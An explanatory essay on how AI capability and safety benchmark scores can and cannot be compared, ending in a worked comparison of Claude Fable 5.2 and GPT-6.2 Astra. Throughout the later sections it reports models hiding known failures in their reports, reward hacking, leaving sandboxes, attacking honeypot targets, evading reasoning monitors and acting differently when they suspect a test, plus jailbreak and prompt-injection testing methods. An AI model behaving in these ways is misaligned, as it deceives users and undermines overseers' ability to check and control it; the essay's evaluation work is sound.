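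Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Four is a small number, and in a release week most of the available scores come from the developer. Epoch acknowledges that developers might cherry-pick the results they publish. It tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad.

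Scores near the maximum also need careful interpretation. With a slope of 0.1, the difference between 95% and 97% is 5.3 index points, more than the difference between 50% and 60%. To allow for this, Epoch's statistical model gives the capability implied by a 95% score more than twice the uncertainty of that implied by a 50% score.

The published intervals are too wide to support many rankings. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, with 90% intervals of about three points either side. The order of these three models could easily be due to chance.

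### How the mix of tests decides the winner

On 16 September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 and did best on mathematics, with 170. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but was ahead of Astra on software engineering, 167 to 164. A mathematician and a programmer could reasonably choose different models from the same data. Astra's two-point overall lead is small if the intervals are as wide as those for the summer's models.

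Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch calculates the separate figures by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the overall index and re-estimating each model's capability using only the tests in one field. Astra's 170 means that it does as well in mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 170. It doesn't mean that Astra is better at mathematics than at programming in absolute terms, because Epoch scales every field to rise at the same pace as the overall index.

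To see how much the mix matters, suppose Fable 5.1 scored 162 in mathematics (an invented figure), and an index simply averaged the two fields, with a share *w* for mathematics. The models would tie when

170*w* + 164(1 − *w*) = 162*w* + 167(1 − *w*)

which gives *w* = 3/11, or about 27%. Astra would lead an index with more mathematics than that, and Fable would lead one with less.

A choice of tests can favour the same company for years. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software than their overall scores predicted. The weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had mathematics scores within a point of their overall scores. Adding coding tests to an index would still probably help Anthropic.

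*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the index, acknowledges that a single number can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities and uses one mainly for simplicity. This is reasonable for tracking progress over several years, when models improve at nearly everything, but much less so for comparing two rivals released in the same week, whose main differences may be in what each does best.

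### When the index itself changes

Epoch re-estimates the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, changes more abruptly.

This index is a weighted average of tests that the company runs itself. Version 5.0.1, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has nine tests and gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Every model takes the same tests, so gaps in the data are less of a problem than they are for Epoch. But the company regularly replaces tests that have become too easy, and a score from one version can't stand beside a score from another:

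| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 (version 3.0) | 51 (version 4.0) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 (at launch, 1 September 2026) | 53 (after revisions that month) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 (September 2026) | 57 (apparently version 5) |

The models didn't get worse or better between these scores. The 73 for GPT-5.2 comes from Aigazine, a weak source, and the 51 comes from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The Rundown AI warns readers to keep Fable's launch score separate from the revised index, in *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs*. The two scores of 53 come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*. The 57 is Astra's score at maximum effort, and Artificial Analysis gives it 43 at low effort.

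Comparing results from different versions of a combined score can make a better model look worse. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first, with a score of 63. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, ranked first in September with 58, but on a newer version of the score.

Some revisions change what the index measures, and others change only the method. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tasks that a model carries out by itself. In August, it introduced new AI graders and a newer edition of one test, which raised scores slightly. In September, it replaced a banking test with one on automating office work.

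Two indices can also disagree in the same month. In September, Artificial Analysis scored both Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53, while Epoch scored Astra two points higher than Fable 5.1. Both results are consistent with the two models having about equal general ability.

### Whether safety has a single scale

A single capability score is useful because models that do well on one capability test tend to do well on others. A safety index could use the same formula, with *C* as a model's safety and *D* as the difficulty of behaving safely on a particular test. However, models that do well on one safety test may not do well on others, and where the results do correlate, the reason may be something other than safety.

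In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each language model's scores on common capability tests into one general capability score. They did this for dozens of models, then measured how closely the results of each safety test correlated with that score. Many correlated closely, including those of TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores on these tests as an improvement in safety, which the paper calls **safetywashing**.

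Among the other tests, jailbreak resistance was much less closely tied to capability. As one would expect, more capable models looked more dangerous on WMDP, a test of weapons knowledge.

If many of the tests in a safety index mostly track capability, fitting a single scale to them will probably produce another capability index. The results of a test of something quite separate, such as willingness to deceive, wouldn't follow the common pattern, so the formula would give that test a shallow slope. Some of the tests that measure safety best would therefore have the least effect on the index.

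Such correlations may not be a flaw, because if more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, whatever the cause. The correlation matters more to someone judging whether a developer's safety work achieved anything, because ordinary progress in capability might have produced the same result.

The link between capability and safety scores matters less when rivals have similar ability. Suppose scores on a safety test rise by 8 points for every 10 points on Epoch's capability index. Two models 2 index points apart should differ by only 1.6 points on the safety test, so capability couldn't explain a 10-point gap between them. It could easily explain the same gap between a new model and one released a year earlier.

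Later work has found safety properties that don't simply improve with capability. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, first asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then pressured them to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, analysed a public competition to attack 22 AI agents and found little correlation between an agent's robustness and its size or capability.

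These findings suggest that safety can be measured separately from capability. They give less support to a single index, because honesty and resistance to attack could also vary independently of each other.

### Who chooses the weights

Without a common factor, somebody has to decide how much each kind of safety counts. In this invented example, two models have very different strengths:

| | Blocks misuse | Stays honest under pressure |
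|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 70% |
| Model B | 88% | 82% |

Model A has the higher weighted average if misuse counts for more than 60% of the index. Otherwise, Model B does. A government worried about cyberattacks might choose A, while a law firm with trusted staff might choose B. More testing wouldn't settle the matter, because the government and the firm disagree about which harms are worse.

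Even with equal weights, the ranking can depend on the type of average. Model A fails in 4% of cases on the misuse test and 30% on the other test, and Model B fails in 12% and 18%. The arithmetic mean is 17% for A and 15% for B, so B looks safer. But A lets through only a third as much misuse as B. The geometric mean, which compares failure rates by their ratios, is √(4 × 30) ≈ 11% for A and √(12 × 18) ≈ 15% for B, so A looks safer. The choice between the two averages depends on whether halving a small risk is worth as much as halving a large one.

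A safety index would also need to penalise needless refusals, so someone would have to decide how many of them should count as much as one harmful answer.

The Artificial Analysis index already contains small choices of this kind. It gives 5% of its weight to avoiding hallucinations, meaning false answers where the model should have admitted it didn't know. Artificial Analysis (2026) found hallucination rates of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. At a weight of 5%, that improvement adds about 2 index points, and at 15% it would add about 6.

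The company also gives 5% of the index's weight to a test of office automation in which a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule. An otherwise perfect model that breaks a rule in a tenth of the tasks loses only half a point on the whole index. That may be sensible for an index of intelligence, but a business that let the model handle its payroll would care much more about the broken rules.

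Missing results are another reason for caution. Epoch's formula can predict a model's score on a test it never took, which is useful for coding or mathematics. But it could be a disastrous mistake to predict from a model's good results on honesty and bias that it would also refuse to help with a biological weapon. A safety index should therefore show the separate results, including any gaps, alongside the combined score.

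### Grading companies instead of models

The AI Safety Index, the best-known index with "safety" in its name, grades companies rather than individual models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, publishes the index, and a panel of independent experts reviews evidence on each company and gives it letter grades. The July 2025 edition covered risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that surpasses human abilities.

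Some of the evidence on current harms comes from testing models, but much of the rest concerns things no model test can measure, such as whether employees can report dangers without being punished. These things matter to a customer or regulator who has to rely on a company for years.

A company's grade is a poor guide to the safety of a particular model. Anthropic's C+ covers the whole company, but its models differ in their behavior and in how strict their filters are. The grades also date from July 2025, 16 months before the November 2026 models were released. Even newer grades wouldn't show whether Fable 5.2 is more likely than GPT-6.2 Astra to exceed a user's permissions.

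Because information sharing counts towards the index's grade, a company can gain credit for publishing a long and unflattering system card, even though such disclosure often counts against it in comparisons of models.

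## A comparison worked through: Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026

Anyone choosing between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra has to compare individual tests rather than rely on combined scores. It helps to make the checks in a fixed order, because an early mismatch can make the later ones pointless. For instance, if two scores come from different tests, there is no use calculating a standard error for the gap between them.

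1. Fix the question. Decide which danger matters, who will be using the model, and what it should be safer than.
2. Match the model version and the safeguards. Compare bare models with bare models and products with products.
3. Match the conditions: the tasks, harness, effort setting, number of attempts and grading.
4. Check the uncertainty. Find out how many trials there were and whether they were independent.
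5. Check awareness and cheating. Ask whether either model suspected the test or exploited a flaw in it.
6. Translate the risk levels by comparing their definitions, not their names.
7. List what is missing, and record it as unknown instead of as zero.
8. Prefer a common tester. If an outside group ran the same test on both models, give its result more weight than the two developers' own figures.

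A pair of figures is *comparable* if a gap between them would mostly come from differences between the models. It is *partly comparable* if it supports a narrower claim, for example that both models have at least a certain level of skill. It is *not comparable* if differences between the tests could produce the whole gap.

One pair of the two models' scores comes close to the first label, though the test has little to do with safety. On ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. The same foundation verified both scores on the same harness, so a reader only needs to check that the effort settings and costs were similar.

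Which safety results matter depends on how the model will be used. A business may want to leave the model writing software unattended, an office may want it to read emails and web pages written by strangers, and a government may worry about criminals with ordinary accounts. The government needs results for the products, meaning Fable with its classifiers and fallback models, and Astra with OpenAI's filters. The business mostly needs results for the models themselves, and there a result for Mythos 5.2 can usually stand in for one for Fable 5.2, since the two have the same weights.

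### Harmful requests

Both companies test how often their models respond safely to requests they shouldn't fulfil. Anthropic's results are in section 4 of the Fable card, where Mowshowitz noticed the slippage on some measures. Most rates were still very high, and he suspects that many of the apparent failures were right answers under a faulty marking scheme.

OpenAI described its method in September, in the card for GPT-6 Astra. Its main set of questions, the Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models didn't yet handle well, because recent models scored close to the maximum on an older, easier set. It ran the questions without the product's filters. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in every category.

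Anthropic also runs many of its misuse tests without the product's filters, so the versions may match reasonably well, but the tasks differ, which makes this pair **not comparable**. Suppose a model responds safely to 99.5% of routine harmful requests and to 90% of hard ones. A developer whose test is nine-tenths routine requests would report 98.6%, while a developer that kept only the hard ones would report 90% for the same model.

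OpenAI warns that even scores from its own earlier cards generally can't be compared with new ones, because its policies, graders and questions change over time. It also retests the latest versions of its older models, whose scores may then differ from those at launch. To find out whether GPT-6.2 Astra handles harmful requests better than GPT-6 Astra, a reader should use the November card's figures for both models, not the older model's score from the September card.

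### Jailbreaks

OpenAI partly corrected a regression in jailbreak resistance by adjusting both GPT-6.2 models' refusals. The summary that thezvi reproduces includes no figures for the regression, but the details are in sections 2.2.3 and 2.2.6 of the card.

Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, which is a claim about the whole product. If OpenAI measured jailbreaks in November as it did in September, it tested the model without the production safeguards. In that case, the two statements fail the second step of the procedure and are **not comparable**.

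Would it help to run OpenAI's jailbreak test on Fable? The September version has two parts. The first is a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks, written by other AI models that were instructed to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI reports the share of these prompts that the model refuses, with a 95% confidence interval. In the second part, an attacker converses with the model and adapts to its answers. OpenAI reports how often the model withstands all *n* attempts, for increasing values of *n*.

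The fixed set would be unfair to both companies. Its prompts target weaknesses of older GPT models, which is why OpenAI says the low scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on this set are to be expected. Fable may not share those weaknesses, so it could look more robust than it is. But OpenAI used one of the attackers to produce training data for Astra, so Astra was trained against the attacker behind half of the test. The other half came from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of the training, so that half would give a fairer comparison. The adaptive attack would be fairer still, because the attacker can look for each model's own weaknesses.

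OpenAI's correction also needs a check of its own, since the adjusted models may refuse more biologists and security staff with legitimate questions.

### Prompt injection

GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in other people's text, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's September card, p. 15). The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, so that test is saturated. OpenAI has already retired two older prompt-injection tests for the same reason.

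Gray Swan, a startup that attacks AI models to test their security, includes Anthropic's models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a published set of risk measurements. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives results for 15 indirect attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with compromise probabilities of 2.3% and 2.5%, and the Claude models were close behind. The worst model, one of Nvidia's, reached 94.3%.

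A reader who set OpenAI's 0.21% beside a Claude figure of around 3% would conclude that Astra is more than ten times as robust. The arithmetic shows how unsafe that is. OpenAI averages over single attacks. If Gray Swan's probability means that at least one of the 15 attacks succeeds, a model that fails against 0.21% of independent attacks would have a rate of

1 − 0.9979^15 ≈ 3.1%

which is about the same as the Claude figure. If Gray Swan's figure is also an average, the gap remains, but so do the differences in the attacks and the harness. OpenAI's figure also belongs to GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.2 Astra. The pair is **not comparable**.

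The tracker is a better source than either card for this question, because Gray Swan uses the same attacks on every model. Gray Swan funds these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It also works with developers. OpenAI had it test GPT-6 Astra against prompt injection, and it wrote 12 new safety tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's model still got a poor result, which suggests that working with developers hasn't made Gray Swan lenient.

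### Honesty about unfinished work

OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. The November card covers this under "Blocker Deception". Someone who asks for a program and reads only the final message might believe the program works even though the model had detected that part of it doesn't.

Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report by The New Stack that OpenAI's own tests show the model is twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen points out that the headline omits which model it was compared with. OpenAI's summary suggests that it was GPT-6 Astra.

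"Twice as likely" is also hard to interpret without a starting rate. If the older model hid a failure in 1% of tasks, the new one does so in 2%, which means 10 more misleading reports per 1,000 tasks. If the older model did so in 20% of tasks, the new one does so in 40%, which means 200 more. A customer might ignore the first increase but stop using the model because of the second.

The developers' own findings are not comparable. OpenAI compares Astra only with its own earlier model here, so its finding gives no rate for Fable. The closest finding that Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's card is from a biology exercise, in which Mythos 5.2 overestimated how novel its ideas were and cited literature that was only superficially relevant. These failures of judgement could mislead a user just as badly, but Anthropic doesn't describe them as concealment. It also says that earlier models had the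 same problem.

Gray Swan has tested both models for a related fault, reward hacking, a form of cheating on tests. UA.News reports a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model, and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were far higher, at 50.9% and 62.8%.

The gap between Astra's 0.8% and Fable's 4.1% may not reflect a general difference between the models. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios, and must have run each several times to get a rate as low as 0.8%. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, so Fable's whole deficit could come from a single scenario. In that case, the result would be very weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Results for each scenario would settle this. Until then, the pair is **partly comparable**. The results give some reason to think that Astra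 games tests less often than Fable, and much better reason to think that both models do so less than Grok 4.7.

Astra's two results are compatible, because a model can make an honest attempt at a task, fail at part of it, and then leave the failure out of its report. Owen advises running the tests and reading the changed code before accepting Astra's report. This is sensible with Fable too, because its rate of such omissions is unknown.

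### Staying within permissions

Anthropic's main figure is 3.1%, for Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox. OpenAI says in its summary that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents at work. OpenAI had reported no substantial attacks by GPT-6 Astra on an off-limits target in its honeypot test, and 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks.

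Those 34 flags amount to 0.06% of tasks, about a fiftieth of Anthropic's 3.1%. But OpenAI's simulation used ordinary work, where a model seldom gains anything by breaking a rule, so the fiftyfold difference mainly reflects how much incentive each test gave the model to break rules.

The honeypot is closer to the sandbox test, because in both the model faces a very hard task and a forbidden way round it. Comparing these two tests would set 0% against 3.1%. The developers' figures are still **not comparable**, because OpenAI offered one kind of target while Anthropic used more than 1,800 scenarios, and because the 0% is for GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.2 Astra.

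The companies may keep producing mismatched tests, because each designs some of them in response to its own accidents. OpenAI has explained how its honeypot relates to the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz lists a section of Anthropic's November card on whether the model will publish harmful content to public package registries, from which programmers download shared code. Each test makes sense for the company that wrote it, but the two companies' results show good behaviour in different situations.

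Test awareness is a particular worry for Anthropic's figure because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 so often express suspicion that they are being tested. Mowshowitz quotes an example from Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business. Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and was familiar with both the paper about it and Andon Labs' practice of publishing misconduct. It treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as possible tests of its character, and took much less financial risk than earlier models. Some commentators replied that Fable was right, since it was in a test whose instructions state that only the model's bank balance counts.

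How much suspicion would it take to explain the sandbox result? Suppose Mythos 5.1 recognised none of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 never broke out of a sandbox it recognised as a test. For Mythos 5.2 to be as prone to breaking out as its predecessor's 21% in the other scenarios, it would have to recognise

1 − 3.1/21 ≈ 85%

of them. That is a lot, though for a model that sees traps in a simulated vending business it isn't absurd. If Mythos 5.1 also recognised and behaved better in some scenarios, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise even more. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but a reader shouldn't treat 3.1% as the rate to expect in an office.

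Astra led Fable 37.6% to 9.3% on the alignment part of GDPx, and these results are **partly comparable**. Much of Astra's gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, so the lead is useful evidence for an insurer and weaker evidence for a software company.

### Cybersecurity

Here the two companies report on several tests with the same names, and a reader who searched for shared names would find three. None gives a usable ranking:

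| Test | Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI's model | The problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Close to the maximum | GPT-6 Astra, 100% | The test is saturated |
| ExploitGym | 341 of 869 tasks solved | GPT-6 Astra, no substantial attacks on the honeypot | One result measures skill and the other restraint |
| CyScenarioBench | 76.3% | GPT-6 Cyber, 61% | The companies used different tasks |

The ExploitGym results are the easiest to misread. Anthropic counts how many ExploitGym problems the model can solve. OpenAI hid its honeypot among difficult ExploitGym problems (September card, page 24) and counted attacks on the forbidden target. A high number therefore indicates skill in Anthropic's test and misconduct in OpenAI's.

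Anthropic's model solved 341 of the 869 tasks, or 39%, but Mowshowitz notes that not all of them have a solution. If only 500 did, the model would have solved 68% of those. A rival's percentage could therefore be much higher just because its developer had removed the impossible tasks.

The 89.6% on rediscovering known vulnerabilities is also weaker evidence than it seems. Mowshowitz mentions in his review that Mythos 5.2's lead shrinks when testers limit how many reports a model may submit. This suggests part of the advantage comes from reporting more candidates. A security team has to check each report, so it may care more about how many bugs a model finds in its first 100 reports than in an unlimited number.

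Anthropic also cites an unnamed security firm. According to Help Net Security, the firm found that every other frontier model it tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. This shows that Mythos finds some bugs the other models miss, but not that it is better than any of them. If Mythos found 60 bugs and a rival missed 10 of those, the rival might still have found 80 in total, including 30 that Mythos missed. A fair report would also give the number of bugs that the rivals found and Mythos missed, and would name the rivals.

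The risk levels aren't directly comparable either. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. Anthropic's scaling policy has no cybersecurity threshold, but in the November card Anthropic judges Claude Fable 5.2 against a "Tier 2", which Mowshowitz quotes, and finds that it falls short. A Tier 2 model could run cyber operations entirely by itself, develop new methods of attack and adapt to stay inside a network. OpenAI's Critical level doesn't require that last ability. A model could reach Critical by writing exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, even if it lost its foothold as soon as the defenders reacted. So the two models could be equally skilled even though one is rated Critical and the other is below Tier 2.

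The evidence on skill is **partly comparable**. It supports saying that both companies' models are very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, but it doesn't support a finer comparison. The evidence on protection against criminals is **not comparable**, because neither company gives a rate for its safeguards that can be compared with the other's.

Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities, without going through Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals. A government that wants to know what an unverified user can do with Anthropic's model therefore has to consider Claude Security as well as Fable.

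### Biology

Anthropic gave teams Mythos 5.2 and asked them to work on one of two scenarios. One concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other concerned rare earths. Graders then scored the reports. Mowshowitz quotes the main results:

- No report, including those from earlier exercises, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the reports that teams wrote with Opus 5.5.
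- In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 participants thought that they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model, about the same proportion as in the bacteriophage scenario.
- Teams also had trouble with the product and its tools, which may have held some of them back.

If a working day has eight hours, 15 days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times the 16 hours that the participants mentioned. This apparent speed-up rests on graders' estimates and measures only the amount of work in a report, so it could be large even if the plan were impractical. The feasibility scores are a better guide to danger, and they are low.

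OpenAI sorts its biology tests by the threshold they inform. According to thezvi's summary of the card, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests for the High level and made a small net gain on tests for the Critical level. These changes have no common unit with Anthropic's working days or feasibility scores, so the two models are **not comparable** on capability, and a reader can't tell which would help a team more. The classifications don't settle this either, because one model could be both "below CB-2" on Anthropic's scale and "High" on OpenAI's.

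The same holds for safeguards. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its full production safeguards, blocked every request for help evading DNA synthesis screening. Anthropic describes a biology filter for Fable 5.2 that covers a much wider range of requests, but gives no success rate. The fairest next step would be to check whether Gray Swan's tracker, which includes tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, covers both models.

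### What each company says got worse

OpenAI highlights its regressions at the front of the card. Anthropic's are more scattered, but a reader can collect them:

| Developer | What got worse | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jailbreak resistance, partly corrected | No figure in OpenAI's summary |
| OpenAI | Reporting of known obstacles | Twice as likely to hide coding failures, according to The New Stack |
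| OpenAI | Ease of monitoring the model's reasoning | Better at evading monitors in some tests |
| Anthropic | Some measures of harmlessness | "Noticeable slippage", in Mowshowitz's words |
| Anthropic | Suspicion of being tested | More than any other recent Claude model |
| Anthropic | Ability to act covertly | Stronger, but not enough to change Anthropic's conclusion about risk |
| Anthropic | HealthBench, adjusted for length | 62% to 60% |
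| Anthropic | PhysicianBench | 68% to 64% |

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, so the rise in suspicion counts against both companies. Claude Fable 5.2's slip in harmlessness is the closest equivalent to OpenAI's jailbreak problem, since both concern responses to harmful requests. Anthropic reports nothing that clearly matches the omitted obstacles.

The number of rows means little, because OpenAI's jailbreak entry could cover several tests and some rows matter much more than others. A model that conceals failures or evades its monitors is a bigger concern than one that loses two points on medical questions.

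Anthropic calls the fall on PhysicianBench noise, and it could easily be right. If the test marks each task as passed or failed, detecting a real fall from 68% to 64% would take about 2,200 tasks per model when the two models are tested separately. Mowshowitz also lists an equal rise on HealthBench Professional, from 63% to 67%. A reader who dismisses the fall as noise has the same reason to check how large that test is before accepting the rise.

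A card can also leave out a change that the developer announces elsewhere. In the Fable card, Anthropic estimated that its progress in AI had sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and concluded that the model hadn't doubled the pace. When it recalculated the figure 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. On 10 November, a day after the release, Anthropic stated in an update to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its AI research threshold, according to Mowshowitz. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Any comparison of the two companies' AI research levels made on launch day would have had to be redone after the update.

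### The labels

Page numbers refer to OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra, and section numbers to the two November cards.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Fable 5.2: slippage on some measures, most rates very high (section 4) | GPT-6 Astra: at least level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Production Benchmarks (page 7) | Not comparable |
| Jailbreaks | Fable 5.2: safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's, by Anthropic's account | GPT-6.2 Astra: regression, partly corrected (sections 2.2.3 and 2.2.6) | Not comparable |
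| Prompt injection | Claude models: close behind Gemini's 2.5% on Gray Swan's test | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% of indirect attacks succeed (page 15) | Not comparable |
| Honesty about unfinished work | Unknown | GPT-6.2 Astra: more omissions than GPT-6 Astra (Blocker Deception section) | Not comparable |
| Reward hacking, tested by Gray Swan | Fable 5.2: 4.1% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% | Partly comparable |
| Staying within permissions, developers' own tests | Mythos 5.2: left the weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: no substantial honeypot attacks (page 24); GPT-6.2 Astra similar on most alignment tests | Not comparable |
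| Staying within permissions, GDPx alignment score | Fable 5.2: 9.3% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 37.6% | Partly comparable |
| Cyber skill | Mythos 5.2: ExploitBench nearly saturated, 341 of 869 on ExploitGym (section 3) | GPT-6 Astra: 100% on ExploitBench; GPT-6.2 Astra: Critical (section 2.1.2) | Partly comparable |
| Protection against cyber misuse | Fable 5.2: blocks high-risk tasks, rate unknown | GPT-6.2 Astra: OpenAI's strongest safeguards yet, rate unknown | Not comparable |
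| Biology | Mythos 5.2: feasibility no higher than 3 out of 10, below CB-2 (section 2.2) | GPT-6.2 Astra: slight fall on High-level tests, rated High (section 2.1.1) | Not comparable |

This evidence doesn't show that either model is safer overall. For unattended work, the two shared tests of conduct give limited evidence in Astra's favour. That evidence is strongest for office tasks in healthcare and insurance, where Astra was more likely to ask before acting. However, OpenAI found Astra more likely than its predecessor to leave obstacles out of its reports, so somebody has to check the finished work. Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5.1 did, which is a good reason to prefer the new Claude model to the old one, but not to Astra. There is some outside evidence that Claude models resist hidden instructions well, but an office that needs a model to read strangers' emails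 should look up Astra's rate on the same test before choosing. The published results don't support ranking the two models on misuse by criminals, whether for cyberattacks or biological weapons.
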